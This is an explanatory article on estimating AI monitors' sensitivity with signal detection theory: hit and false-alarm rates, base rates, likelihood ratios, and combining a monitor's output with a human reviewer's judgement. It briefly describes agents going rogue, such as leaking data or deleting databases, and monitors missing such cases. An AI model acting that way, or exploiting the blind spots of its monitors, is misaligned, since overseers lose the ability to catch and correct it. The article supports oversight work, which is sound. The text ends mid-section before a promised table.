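# Estimating an AI Monitor's Sensitivity So That Reviewers Know How Much to Trust Its Alerts

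## What is a monitor's sensitivity, and why does a reviewer need to know it?

An AI monitor is an automated system that reads what another AI system does and flags some of it as possibly harmful. The other system is often an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as running code, opening files or sending messages. A monitor can be a simple classifier, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes language models as a common choice. A language-model monitor reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before acting), or both. Some monitors block an action before it takes effect. Others raise an alert for a human reviewer to assess.

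A reviewer sees very few of the transcripts that a monitor checks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the AI developer Anthropic has published about its own agents. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people then read about 50 of them.

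These figures put an upper bound on how often the monitors flag harmless transcripts. If nearly all transcripts are harmless and the monitors flag at most two in a thousand, then they flag at most about 0.2% of the harmless ones. The figures don't show how many bad transcripts the monitors miss. If bad transcripts are rare enough, the weekly count of alerts would look much the same whether the monitors missed a tenth of them or nine tenths.

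### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

A hypothetical company's agents run 10,000 sessions, each consisting of one task from start to finish. In 50 of them, the agent does something truly bad. The company's monitor flags 80% of the bad sessions and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 40 hits | 10 misses | 50 |
| Harmless sessions | 199 false alarms | 9,751 correct rejections | 9,950 |
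| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The hit rate, H, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, which is 40 of 50, or 0.80. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless cases that it flags, which is 199 of 9,950, or 0.02. The remaining cases in each row are misses and correct rejections, so H and F together describe the monitor's errors completely. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, which is 0.5% here, and it depends on the agents and their work.

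The invented rates are close to those developers report. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding and gives it a priority score for human review. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations. "Potentially harmful" here means that a stronger classifier flagged the conversation. The 78% therefore leaves out any harmful conversations that classifier missed, and the true hit rate could be different.

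A monitor's hit rate means little without its false-alarm rate. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) used language models as monitors to judge whether an agent had made a decision its user should hear about. Each test set had 50 samples with such a decision and 50 without. On one set, GPT-5.6 Luna, working from the raw record, had a hit rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 28%. On another, its hit rate was 90%, but its false-alarm rate was 88%. It flagged nearly every sample in that set, so its alerts gave the user almost no information.

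The rates also depend on what counts as one case. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) evaluates a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, for catching agents at the moment they leak information. Its threshold corresponded to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call, where a call is a single action by the agent, yet 59% of whole episodes contained at least one flag. Someone reviewing single calls would see relatively few flags, but halting the agent at the first flag would interrupt most episodes. In the invented company, a case is always one session.

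### Two meanings of "sensitivity"

"Sensitivity" means different things in medicine and experimental psychology. In medicine, a diagnostic test's sensitivity is its hit rate, the chance that it detects the disease in a sick patient (Landy, *Signal Detection Theory*). Machine learning researchers call this recall. Psychologists usually mean d' ("d-prime"), a measure of how well a detector separates bad cases from harmless ones, wherever its threshold is set. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, uses the psychologists' meaning.

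The difference matters because anyone can raise a hit rate by lowering the threshold. A monitor that flags every session has a hit rate of 100% and is useless. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which measures fraud detection for agents that spend money, shows the effect on a working detector. The detector caught 26% of the bad cases when refitted to a review budget of 1%, 44% at budgets of 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. The hit rate rose because the operator agreed to review more cases, not because the method improved.

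Signal detection theory separates the quality of the evidence from the readiness to raise an alert. It grew out of work in the 1950s on picking out signals in noisy communication channels, and researchers have since applied it in fields including baggage screening and medical imaging.

The standard version of the theory, the equal-variance normal model, assumes that each case gives the detector a single number, the strength of the evidence that something is wrong. For a language-model monitor, this number can be thought of as a suspicion score. Scores for harmless cases form a bell curve around a low average, and scores for bad cases form one with the same spread around a higher average. The two curves overlap, so some harmless cases look worse than some bad ones. The monitor raises an alert whenever the score exceeds a threshold. H is then the fraction of the bad curve above the threshold,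 and F is the fraction of the harmless curve above it.

To get from the two rates back to the curves, one uses the function z, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A share of one half gives z = 0, larger shares give positive values and smaller shares negative ones. The two quantities of interest are:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

For the invented monitor, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.02) is −2.05. The average bad session therefore lies 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold, and the average harmless session lies 2.05 below it. The distance between the two averages, d', is about 2.9. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the averages, which is about 0.6 here. A positive c means the monitor is conservative and raises an alert only when the evidence is stronger than the midpoint.

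With d' fixed at 2.9, the company can move the threshold and read off what would happen to its 10,000 sessions:

| c | H | F | Hits | False alarms | Share of alerts that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 0.42 | 0.001 | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.074 | 46 | 735 | 6% |
| −0.61 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 49 | 1,990 | 2% |

All four rows describe the same monitor. Plotting H against F for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A monitor that cannot discriminate has a straight diagonal line, and a higher d' bends the curve closer to the top left corner, where H is 1 and F is 0. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its curve, but only better evidence, or better use of it, moves the monitor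 to a higher curve.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* reports its probe's rates at two thresholds, which allows a rough check of this on real data. At the looser threshold, the probe caught 82% of leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak. At the stricter one, it caught 21% and flagged 0.1%. Judged by hit rate alone, these could be a good detector and a poor one. The formulas give a d' of about 2.5 at the looser threshold and 2.3 at the stricter one, while c rises from about 0.35 to 1.95. The test contained only 38 leaking calls, far too few to distinguish 2.5 from 2.3, so the figures are consistent with a change in threshold alone.

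A change of model can have the same effect without anyone intending it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back from tasks they should not carry out, and counts it as a hit when they do. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, d' hardly moved, from 1.27 to 1.32, but c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Under the standard signal-detection model, that corresponds to a fall in the hit rate from about 56% to about 46%. The newer model had mostly become readier to act, but someone who tracked only the hit rate would conclude that it was worse at recognising such tasks.

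A monitor's d' is independent of the threshold only if the two curves are normal and equally wide. Bad cases may well vary more than harmless ones, since there are many ways to misbehave. If they do, the d' computed from a single pair of rates changes with the threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends fitting a version of the model with unequal spreads, partly for this reason. Even when the standard model holds, d' depends on the set of cases as well as the monitor. If the bad behaviour becomes subtler, d' falls, although the monitor is unchanged.

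### What an alert is worth

A reviewer with an alert on the screen does not know whether the session is bad, so neither H nor F answers the reviewer's question directly. H is the chance of an alert given a bad session. The reviewer wants the reverse, the chance of a bad session given an alert, which is the predictive value of the alert. With p for the base rate:

predictive value of an alert = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

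In the example this is 40 divided by 239, or about 17%. About five alerts in six are false, even though the monitor catches four fifths of the bad sessions and wrongly flags only about one harmless session in fifty. Harmless sessions outnumber bad ones 199 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces more alerts than catching most of the bad ones. The probe above shows the same pattern at its looser threshold, where only 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks.

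Silence has a predictive value too. Of the 9,761 sessions that the monitor passes over, 10 are bad, so a silent session is harmless with a probability of 99.9%. That sounds like strong reassurance, but a session picked at random was already harmless with a probability of 99.5%. Silence has cut the risk from one in 200 to about one in 1,000, and an alert has raised it from one in 200 to about one in six. (The factor by which each output changes the odds is its likelihood ratio.)

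Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The monitor classifies 97.9% of sessions correctly, but one that never raised an alert would score 99.5%. The area under the ROC curve, a popular summary in machine learning, also makes the monitor look more useful to a reviewer than it is. Landy explains that the area equals the chance that a detector picks the right case when shown one of each type. For a d' of 2.9, this is about 98%. But reviewers don't see sessions in such pairs, and the area leaves out both the base rate and the threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* points out that two models with the same area can have very different criteria.

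The base rate matters as much as anything in the monitor's design. Suppose the company installs the same monitor, with the same H and F, on a group of agents that misbehave in 500 sessions out of 10,000. The monitor produces 400 hits and 190 false alarms, so 68% of its alerts are real. On a better-behaved group with 5 bad sessions in 10,000, it produces 4 hits and about 200 false alarms, so only 2% of its alerts are real. A reviewer who moves from the first group to the second and trusts alerts as much as before will trust them far too much, even though the monitor has not changed.

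### The monitor and the reviewer as one system

People worked with automated alarms long before there were AI agents to monitor. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) considers automated factories, airliner flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic subsystem alerts a human operator, who then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Sorkin and Woods modelled the operator and subsystem as a single detection system with two noisy channels. The channels are partly correlated, so the operator and subsystem tend somewhat to err on the same cases. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to get the best hit and false-alarm rates from the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this does not give the best combined performance, and that designers could improve it a great deal by taking the operator's workload into account when they choose the threshold.

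A rough calculation with the invented company shows how this can happen. Suppose its one reviewer has time to read 50 sessions, picks them at random from the alerts and recognises every bad session on reading it. A designer who cares equally about the two error rates sets the threshold at c = 0. The monitor then flags 46 of the 50 bad sessions but also raises 735 false alarms, so the reviewer's 50 readings turn up only about 3 bad sessions. At the strict threshold of c = 1.64, the monitor flags only 21 bad sessions, but there are just 31 alerts in all, so the reviewer reads every one and finds all 21. The strict threshold gives a far better result, even though the monitor misses more bad sessions, because the reviewer's time is limited.

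That calculation assumed a reviewer who never makes a mistake, but real reviewers do. Signal detection theory can describe their errors in the same terms as the monitor's. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, say that one of the theory's advantages is that it gives a common measure for the performance of people, machines and the two combined. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who oversee AI. An overseer has a sensitivity, which is how well they can detect errors in a system's outputs, and a response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one. Langer and colleagues also consider unfair outputs, and they note that nobody can score the detection of unfairness without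 first choosing a standard of fairness. Similarly, a company has to decide what makes a session bad before it can count its monitor's hits and misses.

How much a reviewer should trust an alert therefore depends on the monitor's error rates, the base rate and the reviewer's ability. A reviewer who is much better than the monitor at telling good sessions from bad should treat an alert mainly as a reason to look at the session, and then judge the session by its contents. A reviewer who can barely follow the agent's work has more reason to defer to the monitor. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise treat error detection as depending on the overseer's capability, how detectable the errors are and whether the available interventions work.

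The reviewer's ability also limits how many bad sessions the pair can catch. If the invented company's reviewer had time for all 239 alerts and recognised 90% of the bad sessions among them, the pair would catch 36 of the 50. At 80% it would catch 32. Either way, it would miss the 10 bad sessions for which the monitor raised no alert. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when businesses can rely on AI agents, shows how much results can depend on the success rate of human review. Lowering the study's assumed rate from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the average share of cases that had to go to a person by 23 percentage points, to about 76%. Of the 496 policies for dividing work between agents and people, 311 then sent every case to review.

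## How far should an alert, or silence, move a reviewer's judgement?

In the invented company, an alert raised the chance that a session was bad from one in 200 to about one in six, and silence cut it to about one in 1,000. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. With 50 bad sessions and 9,950 harmless ones, the prior odds that a session is bad are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199.

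With the monitor's H of 0.80 and F of 0.02, the odds among flagged sessions are 50 × 0.80 to 9,950 × 0.02, or 40 to 199. Among silent sessions they are 50 × 0.20 to 9,950 × 0.98, or about 1 to 975. In general:

odds after an alert = prior odds × H / F

odds after silence = prior odds × (1 − H) / (1 − F)

Each multiplier is the likelihood ratio of one output, and is the weight a reviewer should give that output. For the invented monitor, the weight is 0.80/0.02 = 40 for an alert and 0.20/0.98, or about 0.20, for silence. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

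Doctors use the same rule for diagnostic tests. *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, a medical overview, describes a test whose positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 10.3 and whose negative result multiplies them by 0.3. These multipliers are called likelihood ratios. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information, as *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* explains, and the ratios do not depend on how common the disease is. The same article equates a ratio above 1 with a better-than-even chance of disease, which doesn't follow when the disease is rare. For example, the invented monitor's alert has a ratio of 40, but a flagged session is still probably harmless.

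The prior odds should include whatever the reviewer knows about the session before seeing the monitor's output. If one in 50 sessions with access to payment systems goes bad, an alert on such a session raises the chance that it has gone bad to about 45%, provided the monitor's error rates are the same for those sessions as for others.

A reviewer can also count an alert twice. Someone who reads only flagged sessions may know from experience that about one in six is bad. That figure already accounts for the alert, so multiplying its odds by 40 again would give a probability of 89%, which is far too high.

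### Which error rate matters for which output

An alert's weight is H/F. F is small for a usable monitor, and cutting it tenfold makes an alert ten times as strong. H can never exceed 1, so there is less to gain from raising it. If F is 0.02, raising H from 0.80 to 1 only increases the weight from 40 to 50. The weight of silence is (1 − H)/(1 − F). When F is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the weight depends almost entirely on 1 − H, the share of bad cases that the monitor misses.

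The table changes one rate at a time, with the base rate still at 0.5%.

| H | F | Weight of an alert | Weight of silence | Chance of a bad session after an alert | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.10% |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.20 | 29% | 0.10% |
| 0.80 | 0.002 | 400 | 0.20 | 67% | 0.10% |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 0.10 | 18% | 0.05% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 49 | 0.02 | 20% | 0.01% |

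Cutting false alarms tenfold turns a weak alert into one that is right two times in three, but makes silence no more reassuring. If misses are cut tenfold instead, silence becomes ten times as reassuring and the alert hardly changes. A company that wants to act on its alerts should therefore focus on measuring and lowering F, while one that wants to leave silent sessions unread needs to know H.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) showed that when break-ins to computer systems are rare, detection software with even a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at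 that false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real. If it catches every intrusion but has a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

The formula implies that an alert is more likely to be right than wrong only if F is smaller than the prior odds times H. For rare events, this limit is roughly the base rate times the hit rate. At the invented company the limit is 0.4%, and the monitor's F is five times that.

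Nearly every silent record is harmless whatever the detection rate, so Axelsson saw no cause for concern about silence. But this is almost entirely because intrusions are rare. The weight of silence measures the monitor's own contribution, and it would be exactly 1 for a monitor that never raised an alert.

### The weights of some tested monitors

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested monitors on step-by-step records of coding agents. In half of the 216 held-out records, the agent goes rogue, for example by copying out secret data or deleting a database. In the other half, it completes the same kind of task faithfully. Their main monitor is a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which judges each step in light of the earlier ones. The table also includes a filter of 847 hand-written rules and a version of the judge built on another model, o4-mini. The weights and predictive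 values follow from the published rates, except for the first and last figures in the 8.1% alert column.

| Monitor | H | F | Weight of an alert | Weight of silence | Alerts that are real, base rate 8.1% | Alerts that are real, base rate 0.1% | Silent records that are bad, base rate 8.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 | 0.05 | 60% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Judge, o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 98 | 0.12 | 90% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
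| Rule-based filter | 86.1% | 77.8% | 1.1 | 0.63 | 8.9% | 0.1% | 5.2% |

An alert from the o4-mini judge deserves almost six times the weight of one from the GPT-4.1-mini judge, but its silence is less reassuring than GPT-4.1-mini's. The weight of 98 for o4-mini is based on a single false alarm among 108 harmless records, so the true figure could easily be half that. The rule-based filter catches nearly as many rogue agents as o4-mini does, but its alerts are close to worthless because they raise the chance of a bad record only from 8.1% to 8.9%.

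The base rate of 8.1% is the share of rogue records in StepShield's larger test collection. Felicia and colleagues call it conservative because other benchmarks report much higher failure rates, but it may be far too high for agents working inside a company. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of records from its internal coding agents in about five months. Roughly 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, at most about one alert per 10,000 records, and many of those came from the company's deliberate tests. Even if every alert was genuine and the monitor missed as many cases as it caught, the base rate would be only about 0.02%. At that rate, about one in 300 alerts from StepShield's GPT-4.1-mini judge would be real.

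Misuse is common in benchmarks but rare in practice, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids scores that depend on the share of bad cases. Instead, it reports the hit rate at a fixed limit on false alarms.

The weights also depend on the test cases. On a larger StepShield set of 1,278 records, the GPT-4.1-mini judge had a hit rate of 62% and a false-alarm rate of 36.4%, so an alert's weight falls from 17 to 1.7. Felicia and colleagues think the harmless records in that set were artificially hard for the judge and consider the smaller set a fairer test. A reviewer would still want to know which set is more like the work they are reviewing.

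### Combining the output with the reviewer's own reading

A reviewer who reads the session as well as the monitor's output has two pieces of evidence and needs a rule for combining them. Robinson and Sorkin proposed one in 1985, called the contingent criterion model. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes it as the most common account of how people work with yes-or-no aids. In this model, the reviewer sees the monitor's output first, then reads the session and forms an impression of how bad it looks. An alert lowers the threshold for calling the session bad and silence raises it, but the scale on which the reviewer judges the session stays the same.

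The standard signal-detection model gives the best size for this shift. Put the zero of the reviewer's scale midway between the average harmless session and the average bad one, so that the averages lie at −d'/2 and +d'/2, where d' is the reviewer's own. Let x be the strength of the evidence in one session. Dividing the height of the bad curve at x by the height of the harmless curve gives e^(d'x), which is the likelihood ratio of the reviewer's own reading. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the reviewer should call the session bad when this ratio, multiplied by the odds after the monitor's output, is greater than 1. In other words, the ratio has to exceed the odds that the session is harmless. Signal detection theory calls this quantity the bias:

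bias = [1 − p(bad | output)] / p(bad | output)

threshold = ln(bias) / d'

Here p(bad | output) is the chance that the session is bad given the monitor's alert or silence. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* states the rule in this form. It is a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment on how people use diagnostic aids.

The next table applies the rule to a reviewer with a d' of 1.5, paired in turn with three monitors of different quality. Half of all sessions are bad, and each monitor is unbiased, with its threshold midway between the mean scores for good and bad sessions. Without a monitor, the reviewer's best threshold would be zero.

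| Monitor's d' | H | F | Weight of an alert | Reviewer's threshold after an alert | Reviewer's threshold after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.2 | −0.54 | +0.54 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 5.3 | −1.11 | +1.11 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 14 | −1.76 | +1.76 |

The average harmless session lies at −0.75 on this reviewer's scale. After an alert from the weakest monitor, the reviewer should still dismiss a session that looks as innocent as that. After an alert from either of the others, the reviewer should call it bad, because the monitor's evidence outweighs the reviewer's impression. (In experiments, people tend to move their thresholds in the right direction but not this far.)

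Because of the division by d', a weaker reviewer should shift the threshold further. With the middle monitor, a reviewer with a d' of only 0.5 should shift it by 3.3, which in practice means accepting almost every output. A reviewer with a d' of 3 should shift it by 0.56, and would then dismiss about 83% of the monitor's false alarms on reading them.

The rule assumes that the reviewer's impression and the monitor's output are separate pieces of evidence with unrelated errors. If the reviewer and the monitor tend to make the same mistakes, the best shift is different. The model also assumes that the reviewer's d' is fixed, though an alert may well make someone read more carefully. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) cites an experiment whose results suggest that people may discriminate differently depending on whether there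 is an alert.

### When misses and false alarms have different costs

For most monitored agents, misses and false alarms are not equally harmful. Letting through a session in which an agent leaked customer data may do far more harm than halting a harmless one. A reviewer can account for this by multiplying the bias by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Both harms result from the reviewer's final decision and are measured against the correct decision in the same case.

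Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which bad cases are as common as harmless ones and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The person and the aid both have a d' of 1. Without the aid, the person's best threshold is −0.693. After an alert it falls to −1.321, and after silence it rises to 0.313. Silence moves the person's threshold further than an alert does because the aid's own threshold is low. The aid flags 79% of the bad cases but also 42% of the harmless ones, so its alerts are weaker evidence of a bad case than its silence is of a harmless one.

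Changing the stakes moves both thresholds by the same amount, so the distance between them doesn't change. Measured as a difference in ln(bias), this distance depends only on the monitor's two error rates. For the invented monitor, it is ln(40/0.204), or about 5.3. When the stakes change, a reviewer therefore needs to rethink the starting point but not the weight of an alert.

The starting point matters a great deal when bad sessions are rare. Suppose the invented company's reviewer has a d' of 1.5. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold after an alert is +1.07, because a flagged session is still five times as likely to be harmless as bad. The reviewer would then confirm only 15 of the monitor's 40 hits, which few companies would want. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to −0.93, and the reviewer confirms 38 of the 40 hits but also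 acts against 114 of the 199 harmless sessions that the monitor flagged.

Some decisions have to be made on the monitor's output alone, such as when a system halts an agent automatically. For these cases, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, use the predictive value of the output to compare the expected value of acting with that of not acting. At the invented company, halting every flagged session is worthwhile if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. Halting silent sessions as well is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 975 times as bad. The best action depends on the monitor's output only when the ratio is between those two values. A company that puts the ratio at three should not halt flagged sessions until someone has read them, however high the monitor's hit rate is.

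### What the pair can gain and lose

Once the thresholds are set, the error rates of the monitor and reviewer together follow from the cases each of them sees. Write t₁ for the reviewer's threshold after an alert and t₂ for the one after silence, and let Φ be the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value (the inverse of the function z). With H and F for the monitor and d' for the reviewer, the supplement's formulas are:

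pair's hit rate = H × Φ(d'/2 − t₁) + (1 − H) × Φ(d'/2 − t₂)

pair's false-alarm rate = F × Φ(−d'/2 − t₁) + (1 − F) × Φ(−d'/2 − t₂)

The first term in each line covers the sessions that the monitor flags, and the second covers the silent ones. With the middle monitor in the table of thresholds, which has a d' of 2, the reviewer recognises 97% of the bad sessions that the monitor flags and 36% of those it misses. Together they catch 87% of the bad sessions and wrongly judge 13% of the harmless ones to be bad. This is equivalent to a single detector with a d' of about 2.3, compared with 2 for the monitor alone and 1.5 for the reviewer alone.

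These formulas assume that the reviewer reads every session. If the reviewer reads only alerts, the second term in each line is zero. The number of hits the pair loses that way depends on the reviewer's sensitivity. At the invented company, with misses weighted 20 times as heavily as false alarms, the reviewer with a d' of 1.5 could read all 9,761 silent sessions and expect to find less than one of the 10 bad ones, because the best threshold after silence is so high that hardly any session would look suspicious enough. A reviewer with a d' of 4 would find eight or nine of them.

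Meyer and Kuchar asked how much a yes-or-no aid can add at best. For each combination of abilities, they tried different thresholds for the aid, gave the person the best response to each, and kept the best result. A person and an aid who each have a d' of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the aid has only 0.5, the pair reaches 1.08. If the aid has 2, the pair reaches 2.06, so the person has added next to nothing. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good. Meyer and Kuchar found that a simple formula fits these results closely:

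best d' of the pair ≈ √(d'ₚ² + d'ₐ² − 0.3 d'ₚ d'ₐ)

where p stands for the person and a for the aid. The formula fails when the two are very unequal. If one d' is less than 0.3 times the other, it puts the pair below its better member, which cannot happen with the best weights. For the invented monitor, with a d' of 2.9, and a reviewer with 1.5, it gives about 3.1. Meyer and Kuchar consider even their best cases probably too optimistic, since a person and an aid often work from related information.

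The pair can do worse than one of them would alone if the weights are wrong. Meyer and Kuchar varied how far the person shifts the threshold compared with the best shift. Too small a shift brings the pair's performance close to the person's own, and too large a shift brings it close to the aid's. The table below shows the effect for the reviewer with a d' of 1.5, again assuming that half of all sessions are bad and that mistakes are equally serious.

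| Shift of the reviewer's threshold | Correct judgements, monitor's d' = 1 | Correct judgements, monitor's d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ignores the monitor) | 77% | 77% |
| Half the best shift | 80% | 91% |
| The best shift | 80% | 94% |
| Three times the best shift | 75% | 93% |
| Unlimited (always follows the monitor) | 69% | 93% |

With the weak monitor, shifting judgement by the best amount adds only three percentage points to the reviewer's accuracy. Half that shift adds almost as much, but three times that shift makes the reviewer less accurate than having no monitor. With the strong monitor, the danger is trusting it too little, since a reviewer who gives it half the proper weight judges fewer sessions correctly than the monitor would alone. So even a rough estimate of a monitor's error rates is useful if it shows whether the monitor or the reviewer is more accurate, because that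 determines whether trusting the monitor too much or too little does more harm.

Meyer and Kuchar add that an aid can be worth having even if it doesn't improve detection, because it may save the person effort. Saving effort is most of the monitor's value at the invented company. The 239 flagged sessions include 40 of the 50 bad ones, while a reviewer who read 239 sessions at random would expect to come across one.

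## What changes when the monitor gives a score or shares the reviewer's blind spots?

The contingent criterion model gives all alerts one weight and all silences another. But many monitors compute a suspicion score before they raise an alert, and a company could show reviewers that score, which contains more information than a yes-or-no output. The invented company's monitor, for example, has a d' of 2.9. Let x be a session's score, measured in standard deviations above the midpoint between the average scores of harmless and bad sessions. The score multiplies the odds that the session is bad by e^(d'x), just as the reviewer's own reading did in the contingent criterion model.

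| Session's score | Output | Weight of the score | Chance of a bad session, given the score | Chance, given only the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.45 (average harmless session) | Silence | 0.015 | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| Just below the threshold of 0.61 | Silence | 5.8 | 2.8% | 0.10% |
| Just above the threshold of 0.61 | Alert | 5.8 | 2.8% | 17% |
| 1.45 (average bad session) | Alert | 66 | 25% | 17% |
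| 2.45 | Alert | 1,200 | 86% | 17% |

A session just above the threshold and one just below it have almost the same score, but the yes-or-no output makes the first look more than 150 times as likely to be bad as the second. Reviewers can also use the score to decide which sessions to read first. If the company's reviewer can read only 50 of the 239 flagged sessions, reading the 50 with the highest scores finds about 26 bad ones, compared with about 8 if the reviewer picks at random.

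These weights assume that the score follows the standard model, and a language model's stated confidence may not. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four AI models to distinguish real photographs, like those people submit in consumer disputes, from AI-generated copies, and to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. None of the models called a real photograph synthetic, but they caught only 32% to 58% of the synthetic ones. GPT-5.1 was among the two weakest when judged by its verdicts. Tan and colleagues then combined each verdict with its confidence rating into a single "looks synthetic" score. GPT-5.1's score ranked a synthetic image above a real one 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people, so the score contained information that was missing from the model's cautious verdicts.

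The ratings were misleading at face value, though. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave a confidence of 5, but only 29% of the time when it gave a 7. Before showing such scores to reviewers, a company would need to find out how much more likely each score is for a bad session than for a harmless one.

### How to weight two scores

Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, worked out the best detection performance that a group can reach, given how well each member detects the signal and how far their observations are correlated. Bartlett and McCarley later applied the model to a person with an automated aid. Each party reports a graded estimate of the evidence, and the pair compares a weighted sum of the two with a threshold:

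Z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

If the two estimates are independent, each weight should be proportional to that party's d'. This is because independent likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms, d'₁x₁ and d'₂x₂, add up. The pair's sensitivity is then:

d' of the pair = √(d'₁² + d'₂²)

For a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 and a monitor with a d' of 2, the best weights are in the ratio 3 to 4, and the pair reaches a d' of 2.5. The same pair reached about 2.3 when the monitor gave only a yes-or-no output. Meyer and Kuchar's formula for the best result with a yes-or-no aid is the same as this one except that it subtracts 0.3 d'ₚd'ₐ under the root, so that term roughly accounts for the loss from hiding the score. The loss is modest in d', but it matters more to a reviewer who has to choose which alerts to read, as the difference between 8 and 26 bad sessions shows.

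A simpler method gives both estimates the same weight, once each is in units of its own standard deviation. Sorkin, Hays and West used this model in 2001, and Bartlett and McCarley call it uniform weighting. The pair then reaches:

d' of the pair = (d'₁ + d'₂) / √2

For d' values of 1.5 and 2, equal weighting gives a combined d' of 2.47, almost as good as the best weights. For a reviewer with a d' of 1 and a monitor with a d' of 3, it gives 2.83, which is worse than the monitor alone, while the best weights give 3.16. Equal weighting makes a pair worse than its better member whenever the weaker d' is less than about 41% (exactly √2 − 1) of the stronger one.

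Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, found much the same limit in pairs of people. Participants saw two brief displays and chose the one containing a target with slightly higher contrast. When they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer. Pairs with similar sensitivity did better together than their better member did alone. The researchers then secretly added noise to one person's display on some trials. On those trials the pairs no longer beat their better member, and most pairs where one member was less than 40% as sensitive as the other did worse than that better member alone. The results fitted a model in which people share only how confident they feel, which leads to the formula for equal weighting. A model in which they also share how reliable their evidence is, which leads to the square-root formula, predicted better results than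 the unequal pairs achieved.

A reviewer can make the same mistake with a monitor's score, because a suspicion score of nine out of ten looks equally alarming whether it comes from a good monitor or a poor one. If the company has converted the score to a likelihood ratio, that ratio already accounts for the monitor's d', and the reviewer can multiply the odds by the ratio directly.

### When both make the same mistakes

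So far the two parties' errors have been unrelated. But a reviewer and a monitor often read the same text, and something in it can mislead both of them. Sorkin and Dai's model, as Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, describes it, treats each member's estimate as the true signal plus two kinds of noise, one private and one that other members share. The correlation r is the shared part of the noise variance divided by the total. For two parties, the best weights are in this ratio:

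a₁ : a₂ = (d'₁ − r d'₂) : (d'₂ − r d'₁)

and with those weights:

d' of the pair = √[(d'₁² + d'₂² − 2r d'₁d'₂) / (1 − r²)]

The table applies this to a reviewer with a d' of 1 and a monitor with a d' of 3. The last two columns show what happens if the pair ignores the correlation and keeps the 1-to-3 weighting, or if it weights both estimates equally.

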